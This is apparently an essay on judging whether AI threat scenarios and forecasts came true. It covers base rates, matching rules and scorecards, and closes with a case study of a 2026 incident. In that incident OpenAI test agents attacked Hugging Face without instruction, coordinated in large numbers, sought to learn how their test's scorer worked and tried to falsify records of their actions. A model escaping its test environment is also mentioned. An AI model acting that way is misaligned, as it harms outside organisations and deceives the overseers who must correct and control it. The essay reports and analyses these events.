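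Scores also depend on how the graders' ratings are combined. Armstrong's percentages are shares of all the ratings. Luu objects that volunteers could skip any prediction, so these percentages do not show what fraction of the predictions came true. He counted 506 ratings, fewer than three per prediction. For the 2009 predictions, Armstrong found that averaging by assessor instead made very little difference. The objection matters more in a follow-up on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, where 12% of the ratings were "true" but only 3 of 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true".

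The graders also disagree about how much a correct prediction should count, which depends on how likely it was to come true without any forecasting skill (the denominator of the likelihood ratio). Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as the absence of a global economic collapse or the wide use of cochlear implants, which had been spreading steadily before he wrote. Armstrong thought that even 30% correct was far better than chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions. When a reader asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he said it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish one.

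Judges will probably overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Hindsight can therefore also lead them to give a method too little credit, by dismissing a surprising correct prediction as something anybody would have said.

### The gradings of "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing AI development year by year from 2022 to 2026. It is closer to a threat scenario than Kurzweil's lists are, because each year follows from the last. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the story's predictions for the first three years.

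| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Published total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Unclear or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

The published totals for wrong predictions and for unclear or partly right ones are each one too low. A commenter noticed this but gave the overall total as 37, when the correct figures add up to the 35 already printed. Elsewhere the post mentions 33 predictions, the sum of the mistaken totals. It also gives an average correctness of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the table implies 1.34, so two digits may have been swapped. These errors don't change the main finding that just over half of the predictions were totally correct. Readers could catch the errors in the totals because the grader had also published the counts for each year.

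The judgments made before the arithmetic matter more than the arithmetic. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition with an occasional quick search, and changed several after discussing them with another forecaster. Someone also had to decide what counted as a prediction, and the remark "The hype is building" became "In 2022, the hype is building". It is hard to say how little excitement about AI would have made that prediction false.

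The grader then tried to automate the work with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The model extracted 29 predictions from the essay, and the grader accepted 23 as valid, including two that the grader had missed. But the model also merged separate predictions, overlooked others, made up dates and judged a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future. On the 0-to-2 correctness scale, its scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average, more than a third of the range.

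The model could not search the web, which explains some of the gap, and the grader expected a better set-up to reduce the gap to about 0.2. Forecasters have since handed more of this work to newer models. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions with "a lot of help from and delegation to" two of them, Fable and Sol. A better model could check the facts more reliably, but somebody would still need to tell it how literally to read a sentence about hype.

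Other readers judged the same essay differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", but lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of the essay's date of mid-2024, an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than in the essay, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The blog's author was working with Kokotajlo on his next scenario at the time, so he was not a disinterested judge.

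For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the journalist Clara Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo. She called it "frighteningly accurate" but was harsher on some points than earlier graders. Kokotajlo had written that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of 2023. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions. Collier lists it among the things that did not happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year. The two graders may agree on the facts and differ on how much bigger a model must be to count as "substantially" bigger.

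The essay also predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as the industry opened many new factories. Collier said that the shortage had got worse and nearly all the factories were late, but she called Kokotajlo "directionally correct" because companies were building them. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated the speed, and said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". An outside judge is unlikely to be able to tell how wrong a scenario was if its own author cannot.

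Kokotajlo's prediction about AI propaganda shows how someone can move from a specific claim to a broader one when judging a forecast. In his essay, AI propaganda and censorship drive ideological groups, including a Mormon one, onto separate technology. In 2025 he wrote, half joking, that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen", but that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were on track. He also gave a counterexample, that Twitter still had many left-wing users. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", and later said that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it.

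A reader who commented on the interview went further and told him that he had been right after all, because chatbots flatter users, platforms remove posts automatically and recommendation systems shape what people see. These claims may be true, and they fit the statement "AI influences public discussion". But the essay had predicted that society would split into separate technical worlds, and chatbots flattering users is not evidence of that.

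Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, contained more numbers, so AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) could measure how closely events matched it. The report put quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

### Why old forecasts can rarely be scored

Forecasting researchers met the same difficulties in much older documents. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser studied how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that makes such forecasts itself. He looked for past forecasting exercises that someone had checked systematically, and commissioned a new study when those he found were unsatisfactory. He concluded that he could learn little from these exercises, and gave seven reasons.

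The most basic reason vague scenarios come to fit events is imprecise wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this could be true for different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score. A vague forecast can also be easy to score if every reasonable reading gives the same answer.

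Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only from the age of 15. People who judge AI scenarios have a similar problem when an incident record leaves out how the AI system caused the harm.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if they gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one if they gave each 90%. The hospital's participants chose the twelve scenarios they found "most plausible", which doesn't tell us how many they expected to happen.

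Muehlhauser could not tell how difficult most of the old forecasts had been, because nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time or extended the existing trend as a baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his studies of expert judgement by offering a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Researchers can then compare the experts with a random guess, which is right one time in three. A scenario is an open-ended story, so it has no fixed chance of being right by luck.

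The remaining reasons concern how people ran the exercises. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since the organisers usually had no plan to check the results. Few of the studies could show which method or habit had made a forecaster accurate. The hospital would likewise be unable to tell whether its one close match came from the procedure or from an experienced nurse who happened to be in the room. It was also unclear how far forecasts from another field and period applied to Muehlhauser's own.

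Some of this also applies to recent, fairly concrete forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that forecast artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. Of its eight verdicts, two are "open" and two are "too early to grade".

### What detail costs and what it buys

Adding detail makes a scenario less vague, but each detail is one more thing that can turn out wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that its writer is bound to get many things wrong.

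Adding details to a scenario makes a match with later events rarer but stronger evidence of foresight. Suppose, for illustration, that a method with foresight gets each detail right 80% of the time, given that it got the earlier ones right, and a method without foresight does so 40% of the time. With one detail, the first method matches 80% of the time and is twice as likely to match as the second. With five details, it matches only 33% of the time but is 32 times as likely to match. With ten, it matches 11% of the time and is over 1,000 times as likely.

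Adding detail to a scenario makes a match better evidence of foresight only if the method could help predict that detail. Suppose the hospital's scenario had given the clerk's name and the day of the week. A method with foresight would be no better at guessing these than a method without it, so including them would make a strict match less likely without making it stronger evidence. Such details also make it easier to excuse mismatches, because a judge who reasonably ignores a wrong name may go on to ignore a wrong route. It helps if the writers mark in advance which details should count.

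Many people who write scenarios would reply that this is the wrong test, because a scenario is meant to prepare people and does not need to come true. Kokotajlo, who calls scenario writing a complement to ordinary forecasting, argues that writing out every step can show that an outcome is more plausible than it seemed, or expose a hole in the plot. He adds that it raises questions nobody had asked and helps people who are arguing in abstractions see what the other side expects. The hospital's staff would have been better prepared in January 2026 if they had rehearsed phoning hundreds of patients after a mass cancellation, whatever caused the cancellation.

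The defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it to excuse a scenario that failed to come true cannot count one that did come true as evidence for the method. Collier joked that a scenario writer at least gets to brag when many of the predicted things happen. She also asked how much the essay's success should raise her trust in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He was treating the scenario as a forecast, which is fair if its misses count too.

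Someone who claims that a scenario prepared people needs evidence beyond its match with an incident, such as whether staff who had worked through it reacted faster or had installed a safeguard because of it. Even a perfect description of an incident prepares nobody if nobody read it, and a scenario that never happens can still prepare people.

### A sample matching rule

A matching rule that lists the attributes to compare can keep the judge from switching between levels of detail. The sample below uses five attributes: the threat model's actor, route and target, plus the kind of harm and a date. The judge compares the scenario with the incident on each attribute and marks it "same" or "different". If the scenario leaves an attribute out, the judge marks it "not stated", which earns no credit. If the incident record leaves it out, the judge marks it "unknown" instead of guessing.

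Five "same" marks count as a match. Four count as a partial match, which the judge must report along with the attribute that failed. Three or fewer count as no match.

The table applies the rule to the hospital's discarded scenario and the January 2026 incident. It assumes that the hospital's own technicians installed the software update, and that the organisers had said all forty scenarios covered the twelve months after the exercise.

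| Attribute | What counts as the same | Scenario, March 2025 | Incident, January 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person whose action starts the events belongs to the same group: hostile outsider, hostile insider, or staff doing ordinary work | A clerk doing ordinary work | Technicians doing ordinary work | Same |
| Route | The same kind of trigger leads the AI system to the same wrong step | An instruction to clear a backlog leads it to cancel unconfirmed appointments | A change in stored data leads it to misread confirmed appointments and cancel them | Different |
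| Target | The same group of people or systems suffers the harm | Patients with appointments | Patients with appointments | Same |
| Harm | The same kind of loss | Cancelled appointments | Cancelled appointments and missed treatment | Same |
| Date | The incident falls within the stated period | By the end of March 2026 | January 2026 | Same |

The result is a partial match that fails on the route. The organisers could object that one safeguard, a limit on how many appointments the assistant may cancel at once, would have prevented both the failure in the story and the real one. If the rule defined a route by the safeguard that blocks it, the scenario would match on all five attributes. That definition suits a hospital deciding which safeguards to buy, while the one in the table is better for testing whether the participants understood how the assistant could fail. Either is acceptable if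 the organisers choose it before January 2026, while nobody knows yet which one will produce a match.

There is good reason to check whether an incident happened by the route a scenario described, because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. Luu found that this was sometimes true of the futurist Patrick Dixon. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that people who were serious about their data would back it up online, but he reasoned that backing up a home computer would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Larger portable disks already existed, and Luu thinks people chose online backup for its convenience. Luu gave credit for such predictions and noted that a stricter reading would have lowered the scores. The reason matters more for a threat model, because defenders put safeguards where they expect the trouble to start.

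Under the same rule, "An AI agent causes a security incident this year" could at best earn a mark for its date. It doesn't specify whose action starts the events, the route or the target, and "security incident" is too broad to be one kind of harm, so the scenario could not match any incident.

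## Counting the hits and forgetting the rest

Even a good rule for matching scenarios to incidents doesn't control which pairs get compared, and often someone chose a pair because the two looked alike.

Morgan Robertson's novel *The Wreck of the Titan* came out fourteen years before the Titanic sank. Believers in precognition cite it as proof of extrasensory perception, according to Simon & Schuster, which publishes a collection of such writings with commentary by Martin Gardner. The collection also includes several poems about ships hitting icebergs in the North Atlantic. People remember these texts because of how the Titanic sank. If it had burned in harbour, collectors would have looked for stories about ship fires and would probably have found some.

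The same thing can happen when someone searches the archives after an AI incident. Suppose a hundred organisations have each archived one threat model and twenty incidents happen in a year, which makes 2,000 possible pairs. If luck alone produces a close resemblance in one pair in a thousand, and the pairs are independent, the chance of finding at least one is about 86%. A published account of that pair may be accurate, but the resemblance is very weak evidence of foresight.

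Some researchers also start from disasters and look back for warnings. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, the former US official Richard Clarke notes how often an investigation turns up an expert who saw the disaster coming and was ignored. He and his co-author R. P. Eddy found this pattern regularly in case studies from several fields. But a search that starts from disasters can't find the experts whose predicted disasters never came, or those whom people heeded in time. Suppose experts give a hundred accurate warnings and people act on ninety of them. Investigators of the ten disasters that follow would find an ignored expert in every case, even though people heeded most of the warnings.

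### The full count

Weather forecasters faced the problem of selective counting as early as 1884. That March, Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. He claimed an overall accuracy of more than 95%, and a critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts.

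| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

By these counts Finley was right 96.6% of the time, which is worse than the critic's rule. But he clearly had some skill, because 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true, and only about two would have if he had issued them at random.

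A similar table for a threat model has only three useful entries: matched scenarios, false alarms and misses. The largest number in Finley's table has no counterpart, because nobody can count the harms that no one imagined and that never happened. Two shares summarise the rest:

share of scenarios matched = scenarios that match at least one incident / all scenarios whose period has ended

share of incidents matched = incidents that match at least one scenario / all incidents in that period

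For Finley, these shares are 28% and 55%. Each of his hits paired one forecast with one tornado. But one scenario can match several incidents, and several scenarios can match the same incident, so a backtest has to count matched scenarios and matched incidents separately.

Suppose the hospital recorded four incidents with its assistant by the end of March 2026, and the judge counts the partial match with the cancelled appointments as a match.

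| | The twelve published scenarios | All forty scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Matched scenarios | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 12 | 39 |
| Misses | 4 | 3 |
| Share of scenarios matched | 0% | 2.5% |
| Share of incidents matched | 0% | 25% |

The organisers can truthfully say that the exercise foresaw a quarter of the incidents, even though 39 of its 40 scenarios never happened.

Either share alone is easy to raise. Finley could have caught all 51 tornadoes by forecasting one every time, but only 1.8% of his forecasts would have been right. If he had instead issued a single warning, when a tornado was almost certain, and it had come true, all his warnings would have been right, but he would have missed 50 tornadoes. The organisers of an exercise can likewise raise the share of incidents they anticipated by adding scenarios, and the share of scenarios that came true by publishing only the most likely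 ones. They can also write one likely scenario in five slightly different versions, so that one match counts as five.

### Matches that luck produces

If each of sixty scenarios has an independent 2% chance of matching a given incident, even if its writers had no foresight, the chance that none of them matches is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The chance that at least one matches is therefore about 70%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* scenarios with a chance *p* each. The table shows what luck alone would produce on average.

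| Scenarios on the list | Incidents | Incidents matched | Scenarios matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 3.7 (18%) | 3.3 (33%) |
| 60 | 20 | 14.0 (70%) | 19.9 (33%) |
| 60 | 100 | 70.2 (70%) | 52.0 (87%) |

A longer list of scenarios matches a larger share of incidents. A team can also raise the share of its scenarios that match an incident, without changing the scenarios, by scoring them against a larger database.

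A lower hit count can be better evidence. Suppose the list of ten matches 8 of the 20 incidents and the list of sixty matches 17. The short list would match 8 or more by luck about 2% of the time, and the long list 17 or more about 11% of the time.

Nobody knows the true chance rate for a real list. It depends on how strict the matching rule is and how common each kind of harm is. Scenarios also overlap and incidents cluster, so chance results vary more than the simple formula suggests. The practical solution is a baseline, in which the same judge applies the same rule to a generic risk list as old and as long as the one under test. If sixty generic scenarios match 13 of 20 incidents and the exercise's sixty match 14, the exercise has added about one incident.

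### Company filings and a shuffled record

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, calculated a chance level for real documents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted the AI risks in these filings, and incidents from three public databases, into the same 24 types. They could check 1,901 incidents to see whether a company that provided or deployed the AI system had already disclosed that type of risk, and found that one had in 852 of them (45%).

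To see what chance would give, they randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, and repeated this a thousand times. The total was again 45%, but it could hardly have changed, because the shuffle preserves each company's mix of risk types and the company's filings probably change little within a year.

The overall figure of 45% doesn't show the large difference between kinds of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, compared with 54% after shuffling. For harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, they had disclosed it for only 1%, compared with 29% after shuffling, so the filings leave out nearly all of this class of harm.

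Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 28% of the incidents before 2023 and 57% of those since, and longer lists of risks probably contributed to the rise. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies were mostly responding to the risks attributed to AI in general after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers don't count false alarms, so a company that listed all 24 types would have scored 100%.

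The 24 types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published frameworks. It held 967 risks when Rao and colleagues used it and 1,725 by the time of this study. If each risk had a 0.2% chance of matching a given incident, the repository would match about 86% of incidents at the first size and 97% at the second. A team could then match most incidents by submitting a copy of the repository as its threat model.

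The choice of incidents matters here too. The study leaves out OpenAI because it does not file with the commission, even though the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### When a false alarm may not be one

Some scenarios still have time to come true when scorers count the matches. A scenario can match an incident on the first day of its period but can't become a false alarm until the last, so an early count makes the method look better than it is. In January 2026 the hospital could have reported one match and no false alarms, because its other 39 scenarios had until the end of March. Scorers can list such scenarios as open and calculate the shares only when the whole group's period has ended. If a scenario never had an end date, they can only leave it out of the shares and say so.

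Even then, scorers need to wait for incidents to be recorded. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the date of entry into a database, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter took more than 485 days. Scorers should still use the date the harm began. When the researchers used the database date for every incident, 106 more incidents seemed to have been disclosed in advance, because filings written after the harm began but before the database entry now counted as advance disclosures.

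Other harms never reach a database, because the databases depend on news coverage and, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, on voluntary reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats their counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. In the study of filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

Scorers can search several databases, ask the organisations that run the AI systems for internal records, and label a false alarm "no incident found" instead of "did not happen". But they can't correct for harms that stay hidden, because nobody knows how many there are. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that, by NASA's own account, the system's reports can't show how often events happen overall. A baseline helps if it covers similar kinds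 of harm, since the same gaps then lower both scores. It helps less if one list covers employees who quietly misuse the assistant and the other covers mass cancellations, which journalists notice.

False alarms are hardest to judge when someone acted on the warning. Suppose that in one of the hospital's published scenarios an outsider emails the assistant and gets it to forward patient files. The hospital then blocks the assistant from sending files outside, and no files leak. Counting this scenario as a false alarm penalises the exercise for what may be its most useful result, but counting it as a match rewards a claim that nobody has checked. Jackson and colleagues describe this problem for risk models.

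The hospital can check its logs for blocked attempts. An outsider's email that failed only because of the new block is a documented near miss, so it counts as an incident that the scenario can match. The hospital can also ask whether files leaked at similar hospitals without the block, although a leak elsewhere wouldn't prove that one would have happened at this one.

Where neither check settles the matter, scorers can report a range. If five of the forty scenarios led to a safeguard and one other matched an incident, the share of scenarios matched is 2.5% if none of the five harms would have happened without the safeguards, and 15% if all of them would have. A scenario should count as having led to a safeguard only if a record dated before the scoring shows that the safeguard was installed because of it. Otherwise the organisers could explain away every false alarm as a harm they had prevented.

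No range can fully correct the comparison between methods. People tend to install safeguards against the scenarios that worry them most, so the matches tend to come from the other scenarios. A method whose best warnings lead to action can therefore score worse than a method that everybody ignores.

### Scorecards that keep their failures

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A "miss" is a forecast that did not come true, which in a backtest is a false alarm. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count half, and 67% if they count in full.

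The State of AI Report chooses, writes and grades its own predictions, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. It also publishes a one-line reason for each verdict, so outsiders can disagree. The full list in its *AI predictions for 2027* contains some generous verdicts. In 2021 the report predicted that small models would match the best score on an image-recognition test with ten times fewer parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It counted this as a hit because a Google model "almost matched" the best score, but that model had only about five times fewer parameters.

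The authors were also inconsistent about forecasts that had not yet come true. They scored one from 2023 as a partial hit, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time", and another as a miss, commenting "Not quite yet". Their rule is never to edit a prediction after publication. But according to a note on a third forecast from 2023, about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". They counted that forecast as a hit.

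The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unlikely events. They add that always predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well, as Finley's critic had found, but they don't calculate a score for that baseline. A few of their hits are predictions of this kind, such as the prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019.

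The State of AI Report's page *The Calls We Got Right* describes eleven forecasts. The first was that opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026. The authors had graded it a partial hit because the November elections had not yet taken place. The page gives the overall totals, but someone who shared only the eleven descriptions would make the record look almost perfect.

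Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. The AI Digest, which organised the survey, chose the eleven questions, seven of which required a numerical answer. Forecasters could skip a question but couldn't replace it with an easier one.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
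| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

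Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out while the survey was open. A baseline forecast of no change from the starting values would have been further off than the median forecast on six of the seven questions and closer on the seventh, public concern.

The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so that question had no answer and didn't count for or against the forecasters. OpenAI therefore decided the outcome of three forecasts about its own models and whether the fourth could be scored.

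*2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements about AI and grades those that had come due. Most of the graded statements overestimated AI's progress. The collection attributes this partly to selection, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had warned that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, seemed likely to arrive in 2025. The collection grades this "Likely false". But the warning was about what AI *could* do, and the absence of such an incident doesn't show that AI couldn't have caused one.

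All three scorecards start from the forecasts, so they leave out events that nobody forecast. None of the nine predictions in the State of AI Report's 2022 edition mentions a chatbot for the general public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A backtest that started from a list of the year's events would have counted the release as a miss.

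## One incident, several verdicts: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test, but nobody told the agents to attack a real company.

The attack began on 11 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research at OpenAI's request. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents had done it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first alarm to 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and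 disclosed its role on 21 July.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's security team had to mount an emergency response, but the attack did no major damage to the company's systems or customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

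### Four verdicts in six weeks

As soon as OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, people began to argue about whether anyone could have foreseen it. In the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented", and a spokesperson repeated the word three days later in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Epoch AI published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) on 22 July, with a headline that continued "should we have seen it coming?" Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, responded in two posts on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *The Hugging Face Incident* and *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, published a personal account on 28 August, which Platformer credits with helping to start a new round of discussion.

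| Who and when | Verdict | Strongest case for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "Unprecedented" | The agents showed state-of-the-art hacking skill against a real company, and the head of Hugging Face called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" |
| Epoch AI, 22 July | The capability was unsurprising, but the details were hard to predict | Several independent tests had shown that the newest models could find flaws in real software and take over realistic networks |
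| Alexander, late July | "The world's most predictable thing" | AI models had cheated on tests for years and had recently come to match or beat the best human hackers |
| Cotra, 28 August | She had been very wrong about five things | She was a specialist who knew of OpenAI's first disclosure, and she still had a mistaken picture of what had happened |

### Capability and willingness

Epoch AI's argument covered what the models could do. It called the model's choice to attack a very important aspect of the incident, but did not include that choice in its argument. Its evidence on capability was strong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found that two recent models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, an attack that AISI estimated would take human experts several working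 days. The testing company Irregular had reported that Sol found previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

How surprising the capability was depends on when the forecast was made. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, already public in February 2026, reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. But Mythos and Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Someone who extended that trend at the start of the year would have expected weaker models by July, unless they updated their forecast as test results came out in spring and early summer.

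Alexander's verdict also covers the agents' willingness to do such a thing unasked. He aimed the remark at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said this was the first security incident he felt "viscerally". Alexander argued that Altman should have expected it because he had read the literature on AI risk. Elsewhere in the same post, Alexander was less certain, conceding that it had been "(just barely) plausible" that AI would not go rogue and try to hack people.

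The best collection of earlier evidence comes from someone who agreed with him. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written in early August, lists incidents from the previous nine months to show that little about the attack was new:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several operations.
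- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies.
- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had left its test environment and, without instruction, posted on public web pages.
- On 1 July 2026, a security company described what may be the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI.

In the Chinese and Mexican cases, people set out to commit a crime and used AI to do it. The ransomware also belonged to a criminal operation, even if its human owners had little to do. These cases are evidence that AI can attack, which is Epoch AI's point. Only the Mythos case resembles the July incident in the way that matters for willingness, because a model under test did something nobody had asked for. That model didn't break into another company, however, and the post concedes that the skill OpenAI's model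 showed was new.

OpenAI reports that some of the agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join. It also found afterwards that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. An outsider in June would therefore have needed to know how OpenAI set up its internal tests to predict what the agents would do in them. It was safe to predict that AI agents would sometimes break rules to succeed, but not that OpenAI's agents would attack another company that summer.

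### Precedent and form

An event can be both "unprecedented" and "predictable", as a hospital's first mass cancellation can be, because "unprecedented" describes only the past. OpenAI itself traced the underlying behaviour back a decade, to an AI player in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

The claim also depends on what people have found so far, since a search of old logs can show that an event was not the first of its kind. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations, according to Digital Spirits, and Meta reported a case in August. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes a September discovery of about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents, going back to May. As far as anyone knew at the time,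 none of these was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

Cotra concluded that she had been wrong about the specific form of the incident: how many agents took part, how much they communicated, what they were after, how readily they took losses to help each other, and how hard they tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Hindsight bias is unlikely to explain why she remembered being wrong. People in Fischhoff and Beyth's study tended to remember having been closer to the truth than they were, which would have led Cotra to report fewer mistakes.

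But her list doesn't measure what she would have predicted before July. She started work on the investigation at the end of that month, and she had misunderstood an event that OpenAI had already described in public, so the list is better evidence of the quality of the July account than of whether the event was foreseeable. A remark by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Platformer, is more relevant to the earlier period. He thought that if someone had posted the story on the forum LessWrong beforehand, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". That is a guess about what people would have said without knowing the outcome, and hindsight usually pushes such guesses the other way, towards crediting people with foresight.

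One person can hold several of these views at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in June 2026 a forecaster gave a 60% chance that AI agents under test would break into some outside organisation by the end of the year. If that happened, she gave a 30% chance that the agents would be OpenAI's, then a 5% chance that the target would be Hugging Face, and then a 10% chance that hundreds of agents would work together. The chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.09%. In August she could truthfully say both that she had thought such an attack more likely than not and that she had put the chance of this one at less than one in a thousand.

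In his posts, Alexander guessed that the unreleased model in OpenAI's disclosure was GPT-6. He apologised for the mistake after OpenAI said it had never planned to release the model. He was confident about the kind of event but got a detail wrong, even after it had happened.

### How the record changed

The account of the incident that investigators gave in August differs from the one people judged in July. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had earlier believed one or two agents were involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, gives Sol a much smaller part than the July disclosure suggested.

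| | Account in July | Accounts in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | One or two agents, as people then believed | About 700 agents, out of about 1,200 that had been in contact with one another |
| Motive | To obtain the solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked (METR); looking up solutions was a primary driver (OpenAI) |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Mainly an internal research model; Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity |
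| Earlier signs | Not mentioned | Unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents since May |

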